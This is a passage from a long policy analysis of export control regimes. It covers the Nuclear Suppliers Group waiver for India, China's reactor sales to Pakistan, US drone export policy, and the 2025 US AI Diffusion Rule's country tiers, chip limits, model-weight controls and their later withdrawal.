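Supporters argued that India would never give up its weapons to join the treaty, so the group had to choose between partial restraint and none. India already had the technology to become a nuclear exporter, and the waiver gave it a reason to follow the group's rules. Rice called the decision a "very big step forward" for non-proliferation. Singh described it as recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008). The American government also wanted India as a strategic partner, and exporters in several countries wanted to sell to it.

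Kimball called the waiver a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Non-nuclear-weapon states had joined the treaty, renounced nuclear weapons and opened all their nuclear plants to inspectors, partly in return for access to civil nuclear technology. India had done none of these things but would now get much the same access. He also predicted that importing fuel would let India use its own scarce uranium for bombs.

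The members could have asked India to stop producing material for weapons or to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, but they made neither a condition of the waiver. In *The Breach*, Hibbs (2010) considered the missing signature a lost opportunity to slow nuclear competition in South Asia. India might have refused either condition, but the members had little left to bargain with once they had granted the waiver.

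### What India bought and how it behaved

Most of the trade has been in uranium. The government told parliament that India imported about 18,800 tonnes between the financial years 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. India's suppliers have included Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and France, according to Outlook Business' *India aims to expand nuclear capacity*.

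The effect on electricity was large. India's Department of Atomic Energy's *भारत-अमेरिका परमाणु समझौते का प्रभाव* (2026), a written answer to parliament, gives output of 17.0 billion kilowatt-hours in 2007–08 and 56.7 billion in 2024–25. Capacity rose from 4,020 to 8,780 megawatts (MW). A comparison of the two shows how much more India got out of each reactor:

- 4,020 MW running without a break for a year would produce 35.2 billion kilowatt-hours, so in 2007–08 the reactors ran at about 48 per cent of their maximum.
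- 8,780 MW would produce 76.9 billion, so in 2024–25 they ran at about 74 per cent, or somewhat more because the capacity figure is from 2026.

Foreign reactors contributed much less. Russia is helping to build four at Kudankulam in southern India, but French and American projects have stalled. India's 2010 liability law let a plant's operator seek compensation from suppliers after an accident, which discouraged foreign companies. The government expects a new law, the SHANTI Act, to resolve this. The United States did most to win the waiver, but no American company has sold India a reactor since. The India Forum (2019) found a wide gap between what the deal's supporters had promised and what followed.

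The evidence on restraint is mixed. India kept its moratorium, brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2014 and aligned its export lists with the group's. Sixteen reactors now run on imported fuel under safeguards. But the moratorium began a decade before the waiver, and India had promised the rest before the group decided. These steps are therefore better evidence that India kept its commitments than that joining the nuclear market changed its outlook.

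Kimball's prediction about uranium is harder to check. Eight reactors remain outside safeguards and run on Indian uranium, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre. They account for about 2,400 MW, or 27 per cent of nuclear capacity. Most of India's nuclear power stations therefore no longer need uranium from Indian mines, which leaves more available for weapons, as Kimball expected. India keeps secret whether it has used the uranium that way. SIPRI's estimate of India's arsenal rose from 60–70 warheads in 2009 to about 180 in 2025, but its estimate for Pakistan, which had no waiver, rose almost as fast, from about 60 to 170.

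### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India and did not get it. China supplied Pakistan with reactors anyway, saying that an older agreement covered them.

Few exporters with existing customers would join the group without the guidelines' exemption for earlier agreements. But an "agreement" can mean a contract for one reactor or a broad promise of cooperation with no end date.

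*Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004) records a hearing that the House Committee on International Relations held that May. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that China might later justify more sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted China to describe the scope of its Pakistani contract in writing before the group admitted it.

Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, cites people present in 2004 who said that China listed for NSG members the goods it still owed Pakistan and told them it did not intend to sell power reactors beyond Chashma-1 and Chashma-2. The list is not public, so outsiders have to rely on the memories of those present.

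In early 2010 Hibbs, a nuclear trade specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, saw two more reactors for Chashma listed on a display panel at an industry exhibition in Beijing. Several members, including the United States, asked China about them at that June's plenary in New Zealand. Chinese officials said only that their exports would follow the guidelines, and many of those present took this to mean China considered the new reactors grandfathered. China later argued that the reactors came under a contract negotiated in 2003, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

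The United States rejected this. An American official told The Washington Times in 2010 that any sale outside the grandfather clause would need "a specific exception approved by consensus of the NSG, as was done for India". The Express Tribune's *West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties* reported that members raised the matter again in 2011. When China agreed to sell two much larger reactors, a State Department official said in the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go* that the sale "extends beyond cooperation that was 'grandfathered'". China never asked for an exception and lost nothing by not asking.

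| Reactors | Approximate power | First connected to the grid | Did China name them in 2004, by Hibbs's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 and -2 | 300 MW each | 2000 and 2011 | Yes |
| Chashma-3 and -4 | 300 MW each | 2016 and 2017 | No |
| Karachi-2 and -3 | 1,160 MW each | 2021 and 2022 | No |
| Chashma-5 | 1,200 MW | Due by 2030 | No |

The five reactors that China did not name have a combined capacity of about 4,100 MW, nearly seven times that of the two it named. China agreed to finance Chashma-5 at a cost of about $4.8 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Karachi 2*.

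The other members could not stop the sale, and expelling China would have freed a major exporter from the guidelines. Hibbs reported in 2010 that the Obama administration was inclined to accept the sale because it also needed Chinese help over Iran and North Korea. When China sold more reactors, the American Foreign Policy Council thought that expelling China would cost the group its international legitimacy, but that accepting the sale would damage its credibility just as much.

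China argued that the reactors were civilian and that selling them broke no obligation. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington said the deal fitted well with both countries' non-proliferation commitments. The new reactors do have IAEA safeguards, and Pakistan is short of electricity. But India's new reactors have safeguards too, and the United States had to seek every member's consent before anyone could sell them to India.

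Analysts disagree about whether India's waiver caused China's later reactor sales to Pakistan. Hibbs argued that the waiver "opened the door". Pakistan had wanted more reactors since 2004, and China agreed only when American, French, Japanese and Russian companies were preparing to sell to India. The Diplomat's *China, Pakistan, and Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2015) calls that argument a "false proposition", because China had helped Pakistan's civil and military programmes for decades.

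That long history explains why China wanted to sell, but not why it waited. Hibbs's account fits the timing better, though it cannot show what China would have done without the waiver. At the least, the waiver made it awkward for the United States to object to the sale. Pakistan also cited the waiver in 2010 as a reason for blocking talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

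### American drones and the missile guidelines

The missile guidelines limit exports of Category I items to "rare occasions" but leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign" judgement of the exporting government. The United States has relied on this discretion to sell large drones that the "rare occasions" limit would normally block.

In July 2020, after some other members would not accept a speed test, President Donald Trump used what the White House called "national discretion" to move drones slower than 800 km/h into Category II. The limit separates the MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, which reaches about 480 km/h, from the Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies at about 880 km/h.

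President Joe Biden's administration kept the change and in January 2025 went beyond drones. In a new memorandum on missile exports, it left the guidelines unchanged but told officials to consider some Category I exports to close partners case by case, including military missiles and space rockets. A day before the announcement, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told Indian officials in New Delhi that the policy would help commercial space cooperation with India.

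That September the second Trump administration announced that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The missile regime has never covered crewed aircraft, so the new policy treated large drones more like a category that the regime's founders had left out. It also made the 800 km/h threshold far less important, since many fighters and some newer drones fly faster.

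Supporters of these changes point to China, which is outside the missile regime and sold armed drones to Middle Eastern governments while the United States was turning some of those governments away. American restraint did not keep the technology from those buyers, and Washington lost both the sales and some influence over how they used the aircraft. Partners that already fly American fighters also had reason to ask why a slower, unmanned aircraft needed stricter controls.

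Critics worry more about what other members might do than about the drones themselves. The guidelines give Russia the same discretion, and a government that wants to sell a cruise missile could find its own reason to read Category I loosely. Unlike India's waiver, the American changes also took effect without the other members' consent, so no other government could insist on conditions in return.

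There is little evidence so far that the changes altered what buyers or other members did. In November 2020 the US government told Congress it planned to sell up to 18 large drones to the United Arab Emirates, but the deal stalled for other reasons. India ordered 31 in 2024, but it already belonged to the missile regime, and the United States had offered it large drones before the 2020 change.

### When exceptions become normal

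One sign that an exception is becoming the rule is that exporters stop asking for permission. The American policy analyst Ashley Tellis, quoted in The Diplomat, counted eight meetings over four years at which the United States consulted the other nuclear suppliers about India. By contrast, China sought no waiver for its later reactors in Pakistan, and the United States sought none for its drones. American policy on large systems also widened, from slow drones in 2020 to selected missiles and rockets, and then to large drones in general.

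Another sign is that former opponents join in. In 2008 Australia said it would not sell uranium to India because India lacked full-scope safeguards, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. Japan had a similar policy, but signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2016. In July 2026 India's Press Information Bureau announced an arrangement setting out procedures for Australian uranium sales, and Australia repeated its support for Indian membership of the group.

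Public objections to China's sales have also become harder to find. On 4 March 2026 the IAEA's board unanimously approved safeguards for Chashma-5, according to Dawn's *IAEA's board of governors unanimously approves safeguards for Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). A board member that opposed the sale would still want inspectors at the plant, so the vote was not an endorsement of the sale. Construction had been under way for more than a year by then, and a refusal would probably have denied the IAEA access without stopping the work.

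The full-scope rule mainly affects India, Pakistan and Israel. India can now buy reactors and fuel from any willing member, and Pakistan can buy reactors from China. Israel has neither a waiver nor a supplier willing to sell it a power reactor despite the rule.

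## The 2025 US rule that sorted countries into tiers for AI chips

The United States set worldwide terms for AI chips in the AI Diffusion Rule under its own export law, and no other country had a vote. By contrast, it had needed every other nuclear supplier's consent to make an exception for India in 2008. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Under the rule, a small group of countries could buy advanced chips almost freely, most of the world could buy them up to a limit, and a third group could hardly buy them at all. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS then told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, so companies never had to meet its main requirements.

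### Why officials wanted a worldwide rule

Earlier chip rules aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from military and intelligence services in China and a few other countries, while the new rule covered large numbers of chips going anywhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the most capable AI models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks, and improve military planning and mass surveillance. Training such a model takes a large cluster of chips, so a government that decided where clusters could be built would have some say over who trained the models.

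Officials also worried about diversion. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier rules did not cover. BIS reasoned that any export, even to an ally with good export controls, carried some risk of theft, and that a worldwide licence requirement would at least let it see where the chips went.

But officials did not want to stop the trade. Foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and American developers might need data centres abroad to serve their customers and stay ahead. US export law treats technological leadership as itself a national security interest, so preserving the American lead was one of the rule's stated aims. BIS chose what it called "staged" diffusion, in which the newest models and largest clusters would appear first in the United States and a few partner countries, then spread further once officials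 understood the risks better.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how far the rule went beyond controls aimed at China. It covered who could import chips, how many they could import, where they could use them and how they had to guard them.

### Who went into which tier

BIS applied two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Eighteen partners met both: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

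The first criterion is similar to what supplier clubs ask of applicants, and a government could work towards meeting it. The second is closer to a judgement about political alignment, and its wording varies within the rule, since the part on AI models refers to activities with significant economic benefits instead of common security interests. BIS also published no assessment of individual countries, so a government left off the list could not tell which criterion it had failed.

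Membership of the supplier clubs did not determine a country's tier. Taiwan belongs to none of them but was in the top tier. Poland and Switzerland belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the missile regime and Wassenaar, but both were in the middle tier, along with India and Israel. Only ten of the 27 EU countries were in the top tier. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), thought the middle-tier countries were alike in that the US government believed they had not yet adopted controls on AI chips like its own. This partly fits the pattern in Europe, where the seven EU countries that adopted national control lists during the Wassenaar deadlock were all in the top tier, but so were some that had not, such as Belgium and Ireland.

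The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Gibson Dunn, it also included Cyprus, an EU member. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these countries. The presumption also applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

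Roughly 150 countries fell in the middle tier, and BIS did not describe any way for them to move up. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) recommended saying openly that promotion was possible, partly so that the policy would not seem designed to exclude poorer countries for good.

### Buying chips in the top tier

A new licence exception let exporters ship any number of chips to a company in a top-tier country, as long as the company and its ultimate parent both had their headquarters in the top tier. Exporters could use it to supply a German company's data centre in Frankfurt, but they would have needed a licence or a different exception to supply an Indian company's data centre in the same city.

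The company that would own the chips had to sign a certification once. It promised that, without permission from BIS, it would not:

- send the chips to any user, or for any purpose, that US export rules prohibited;
- pass them to a company located or based outside the top tier;
- rent them to such a company for training an AI model large enough to fall under the rule's own limit.

The exporter then had to tell the buyer, with each shipment, that it was using the exception. The exporter had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, about the computing power of 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

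The promise about renting addressed a gap in the earlier rules. A Chinese company that could not import chips could still use them over the internet by renting time in a foreign data centre. Gibson Dunn called this a loophole that had troubled officials for several years. But the promise covered only the training of very large models. A company could still rent the chips to foreign customers for training smaller models or running finished ones, unless another export rule barred the customer.

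### Small orders and country allocations

How a buyer in the middle tier could get chips depended mainly on how much computing power it wanted. Dividing each limit by 15,832, the TPP of one H100, gives the limit in H100-equivalents.

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| Country allocation with government assurances, at most | 1,580 | 99,800 |
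| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The results are so close to round numbers that officials probably chose a number of H100s first and then calculated the TPP. Because the limits were in TPP, a buyer could choose any mix of chips. A chip twice as powerful as the H100 would count twice as much toward the limit.

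A company that wanted no more than 1,700 H100-equivalents in a calendar year needed no licence. It had to buy directly, not through a distributor, and certify that the order would not take it over the limit. The exporter had to send the certification to BIS within 30 days and report shipments of about 200 H100-equivalents or more in advance.

BIS wanted to let universities and ordinary businesses buy a limited number of chips without applying for a licence. The Carnegie Endowment thought that most of them needed far fewer chips than the limit allowed, and that a company could set up several shell companies to get more. The rule made this harder by applying a single limit to an ultimate parent and its known subsidiaries, but companies that hid their common owner could still have evaded it. Thirty such companies, each buying the maximum, could have imported more in one year than their country's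 entire three-year allocation. The Carnegie Endowment suggested starting the limit at about 300 H100-equivalents and doubling it each year for three years.

Exporters needed a licence for larger orders. BIS would normally approve applications until the country had received 49,900 H100-equivalents under licence, and refuse them after that. This limit covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, and chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted towards it. Each application had to include a purchase order, and licences normally lasted one year. These conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation for chips it might never buy. BIS also promised to publish how much of each country's allocation it had licensed.

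The rule gave every middle-tier country the same allocation, regardless of population. Iceland would have received roughly one H100-equivalent for every eight people, and India one for every 29,000. The Carnegie Endowment expected the limit to be enough for most countries but thought India would reach it quickly.

A government could raise its country's allocation to up to double the original amount by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS created a list of countries that had given this assurance, but the list was empty when the rule came out. An exporter that wanted more than the allocation could name foreign officials for the US government to contact, so a company's order could have started a negotiation between governments.

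A country's allocation covered only the most tightly controlled group of chips, so Nvidia's H20 did not count toward it, as the research firm Rhodium Group noted in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Gaming graphics cards had a separate exception. Another exception let private companies outside the bottom tier receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train models with them. A server factory in Mexico could therefore import chips for its products without using any of Mexico's allocation.

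### National validated end users

A validated end user is a data-centre owner that BIS has approved in advance, so its suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule divided it into a national and a universal version. A company from outside the bottom tier could apply for national status but needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate.

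An approved company could have a total of up to 40,000 H100-equivalents installed in that country in the first quarter of 2025. This cumulative limit rose by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter, reaching 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips would not count against the country's allocation. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own limit.

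By 2027, one approved company could therefore have had more than six times as many chips in a country as all the buyers using ordinary licences there combined. BIS set the country allocation low partly to encourage companies to apply for national status, which gave BIS much more control over how they used and guarded the chips.

The applicant had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding American security standard for cloud services, and have an outside assessor certify this every year. Its server rooms could have no windows. It needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time, and it had to vet everyone who could enter without an escort. It also had to show how it would prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers, since a chip moved far away would respond more slowly.

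Other conditions concerned the company's dealings with China. It had to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American company, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from countries in the bottom tier. It could have no ties, including joint research, to the military or intelligence users named in US export rules. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria for enrichment plants, these terms required a buyer to guard what it bought and also to adopt the supplier's policy towards other countries.

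The company had to report its chips and customers to BIS every six months, and BIS could inspect its records on site. One passage of the rule also required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, though another said only that officials might seek one. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could withdraw the company's status, so a company that had met every condition could still lose access to chips because of a diplomatic dispute.

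### Universal validated end users and a company with a million chips

Only companies from the top tier could get universal status. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, under much the same security conditions. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications for universal status within 30 days and promised to add no requirements beyond the published ones. It set no deadline for national applications and reserved the right to add requirements for those applicants. But a universal validated end user had to tell BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data centre, and 60 days before it moved chips from one country to another.

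In place of a fixed number of chips, it faced limits on how it divided them among countries. An American cloud company that owned one million H100-equivalents would have had to keep within these:

- **In the United States:** at least 500,000, because no more than 50 per cent could be abroad.
- **Outside the top tier:** at most 250,000, or 25 per cent.
- **In any one middle-tier country:** at most 70,000, or 7 per cent.

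The company would need to use at least four middle-tier countries to place all 250,000 there, because three could hold only 210,000. That would leave at most 250,000 for the 18 partner countries. If the company put none in the middle tier, it could put up to 500,000 in the partner countries.

The percentages also limited how the company could grow. If it had 70,000 H100-equivalents in India and wanted 80,000, its worldwide total would have to rise from 1,000,000 to 80,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 1,143,000. It would have to buy 143,000 more to install 10,000 of them in India. A German cloud company of the same size would face the same 25 and 7 per cent limits but would not have to keep half of its chips in Germany.

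An Indian competitor without validated status could buy 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, plus whatever it could get of the 49,900 shared with other Indian buyers. With national validated status, it could buy far more.

| | American company with universal status | Indian company with national status |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum at home | None | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Maximum in another middle-tier country | 7 per cent of its total | The same as at home, with a separate approval |
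| Can it train a model above the rule's limit at home? | Yes | Only with permission from BIS |
| Deadline for BIS to decide on its application | 30 days | None stated |

The Indian company could have had more chips in India than the American one. Its limit there would have passed 70,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 and reached 320,000 in 2027. To be allowed 320,000 in India, the American company would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide. But the American company could have kept adding chips at home, where the rule set no maximum. To own a million in 2027 under national status alone, the Indian company would have needed approvals in at least four countries.

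The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said American companies could also apply for national status. The percentage limits applied only to companies with universal status, so an American company with only national status could apparently have avoided them. BIS did not explain what would happen if a company held both statuses.

### The control on closed model weights

The rule also controlled model weights, because a company that could not buy enough chips to train an advanced model might try to obtain a finished one instead. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards more easily. Thieves can also send copies of the weights anywhere in the world in moments, so a single leak is very hard to reverse.

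The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer has not published, if training it took 10²⁶ operations or more. The rule shows how to estimate that number:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of training data

Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit.

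An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a large cluster, a single chip would need about 2.9 million days to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. With 1,700 H100s, a year's worth of small orders, training would take almost five years. With a country's whole allocation it would take about two months, and with 320,000 H100s, nine days. The small-order limit would thus have kept a buyer well below the frontier, but the larger limits would have allowed one to reach 10²⁶. BIS relied on a separate promise from validated end users not to train such models outside the top tier, or for customers from outside it, without permission.

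Developers can also train a model on text generated by another model, which could make the new model appear to have taken less computation to train than it did. If more than 10 per cent of the training used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that text. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

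BIS would by default refuse licences for controlled weights to companies from outside the top tier. A company from the top tier could receive them without a licence and store them anywhere outside the bottom tier, if the site met strict security conditions. One condition was that any connection fast enough to copy the weights out within six months could give access only through a narrow, closely checked interface. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is only about 63 kilobytes per second.

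The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips could have sent the weights to its own secure data centre in India, but would have needed a US licence to send them to an Indian company. Gibson Dunn thought that few closed models of this size would escape the rule, but doubted that BIS could enforce it abroad or that all foreign developers would accept its authority.

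BIS did not restrict published model weights. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since no one would have reason to steal them. The limit would therefore have risen as open models improved, even if a Chinese company had published them. The rule put no new restrictions on using closed models over the internet, so customers in the middle tier could continue to do so.

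### What the United States spared itself

The list of top-tier countries included the United States itself. This made no difference to domestic sales, which are not exports, but it gave American companies top-tier treatment when they built abroad. BIS set no limit on how many chips anyone could install in the United States or on the models that American companies could train there. The 18 partner countries on the list had no cap on chips either, though the US government could change the list without their agreement.

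The limits for national validated end users are the clearest sign that the US meant to keep a lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security set them to allow clusters about "12 months, or one generation, behind" the size it expected the most advanced models to need. The limit for early 2026 was 120,000 H100-equivalents, so officials apparently expected a leading developer to need a cluster of about that size in early 2025, when a company with national status could have only 40,000. Better security could exempt a company from the country allocation, but the limits would still have kept it behind the frontier.

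The nuclear-weapon states' exemption from full-scope safeguards is also unequal, but it rests on a treaty that nearly every country has joined, while the chip rule had no such agreement behind it. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the rule as a "two-tiered world order" in which a few countries would dominate the rest. BIS had a security argument for keeping the largest clusters close to home, where it could protect them better. But it could not easily separate that argument from its aim of preserving American leadership, because the same limits served both.

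The rule also restricted American companies. Chip makers needed a licence or an exception for every foreign sale of their best data-centre products, including sales to countries such as Poland that had needed neither before. Cloud companies with universal status could not train a model above the limit in a middle-tier country without permission. They also could not rent out chips to an Indian company for that purpose, even if the chips were in Virginia. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export rules for telling companies what share of their computing power to keep in particular places. The Carnegie Endowment accepted that most of the companies' computing power should stay in the United States but thought the 7 per cent limit added little security, given the 25 per cent limit and the other safeguards.

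The 50 per cent limit restricted American companies but favoured the United States as a place to build. It applied only to companies that wanted universal status. A company that built only in the United States and partner countries could have used the top-tier exception and put as many chips as it liked in Japan or Norway. If a company also wanted to build in middle-tier countries, the supply of American electricity could have limited its business everywhere. If it could find enough power for only 300,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, it could have put no more than 300,000 in the rest of the world.

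## How the tiers were dropped and what replaced them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally withdrew the tiers on 19 November 2026. For the 18 months in between, access to AI chips depended on older rules, on deals between governments and, for China, on a new licensing policy. Most middle-tier countries now have easier access than the tiers would have given them, but five countries that needed no licences before the tiers need them now.

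### Objections to the tiers and the replies

Polish ministers protested that the rule ranked Poland, a NATO member with close military ties to Washington, below allies such as Germany and Spain. The European Commission also objected, and on the day BIS released the rule, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also divided the EU's single market by putting member countries in different tiers. A German company can normally sell equipment to a Polish company as easily as to another German one, but it would have needed a US licence or an exception to sell it advanced chips.

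Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration in February 2025 to keep the security standards for data centres but drop the quantity limits. He argued that the limits would make customers in countries such as Poland and India doubt that they could count on American chips and turn to China.

Both companies stood to lose sales, and China had few chips to offer at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese customers. But a data centre takes years to plan, so a buyer might reasonably have worried about supply in 2027 and beyond. Nobody can test Smith's prediction, because the limits never applied.

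The Biden administration defended the rule by arguing that large clusters abroad were a risk in themselves. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Alan Estevez, then the bureau's head, described the aim as "responsible diffusion". The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule and wanted the limit on small orders lowered.

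The White House also said that the rule would make licensing simpler. This was true for some middle-tier countries. Since 2023, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had needed a licence to buy even one H100, and under the tiers it could have bought 1,700 a year without a licence. Polish and Indian companies had needed no licence, so the new system only added to their burden.

### A rule that stayed on the books

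On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the decision came amid protests from industry and American allies.

The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, so an American exporter still legally needed a licence or an exception to send H100s to Warsaw. It could ship them without either, but only by relying on a press release that officials could reverse at any time. Some parts of the rule restated older requirements, and exporters could not be sure whether BIS had stopped enforcing those too.

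In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to reject it.

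BIS published two versions of its announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule, one saying that it had "announced" the rescission and the other that it had "initiated" it. The Commerce Department told GAO that the announcement only began the process. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (12 May 2026), GAO accepted this for the rescission because the department had not yet taken any of the legal steps needed to repeal the rule.

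By contrast, GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce met the legal definition of a rule, because it applied to every exporter, had future effect and changed policy. The department argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, and that this was not a final action. GAO replied that the instruction to staff was definite and that BIS had not offered it as a draft or asked for comments. The department should therefore have sent it to Congress.

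GAO cannot overturn an agency's policy, and BIS did not start enforcing the tiers after the decision. The missing step still mattered because Congress never had a formal chance to vote on a change affecting about 150 countries. The Biden administration had also been hasty, issuing the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office and asking for public comments only afterwards.

### Deals with Gulf states

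President Donald Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the BIS announcement. During the visit Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state, with 18,000 of its latest chips as a first order. Two days later the United States and the UAE announced plans for a very large group of data centres in Abu Dhabi.

Reuters reported that the two governments had a preliminary agreement allowing the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. Even if each chip counted as only one H100, one year's imports would be ten times the country's three-year allocation under the tiers. In return, the UAE promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

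The first approvals for the two Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 and the same for Humain. A GB300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, so each company's share can be compared with the old limits:

- 35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents.
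- A country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 49,900, or 99,800 if its government gave security assurances.
- A company with national validated status could have had 100,000 in one country by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026.

G42 could therefore have reached a similar number under the tiers if it had met the conditions for validated status, though BIS might have refused an application. The main difference was how a buyer qualified. The conditions for validated status were public and the same for every applicant, while the terms of the Gulf deals were negotiated privately with buyers who could offer very large investments. A poorer country could have improved its data-centre security to meet a published standard, but it could not have matched the UAE's investments.

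Exporters still had to apply for licences under the deals, and officials could approve chips in stages or hold them back while other parts of a deal were unfinished. This gave Washington continuing influence over the buyer but left the buyer less certain of supply than a published limit would have.

### Pax Silica and the withdrawn draft

In December 2025 the United States formed Pax Silica with several partners to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to finished chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February.

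The grouping resembles a supplier club in some ways, since its members hold important parts of a technology and want to keep rivals from controlling it. But the declaration has no control list, no common licensing rules and no duty to consult before a sale. The grouping also includes countries from different tiers, such as Japan and Australia from the top tier and Israel, India and the UAE from the middle. Membership did not guarantee access to chips. The UAE still needed licences after it joined, and in November 2026 the United States imposed a new licence requirement on Singapore.

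BIS meanwhile worked on a general replacement for the tiers. A draft reportedly made large chip purchases depend partly on investment in the United States, which would have extended the Gulf bargain to other countries. The administration withdrew the draft in March 2026. Such a rule would have been hard to defend as a security measure, because a foreign company's investment in the United States does little to stop someone stealing chips from its data centre at home.

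### H200 sales to China

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies the new policy to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

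Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits. It has the same computing power as the H100 and reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a memory speed of 6,000 and a TPP of about 20,900, just under the computing limit. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory speed of about 8,000.

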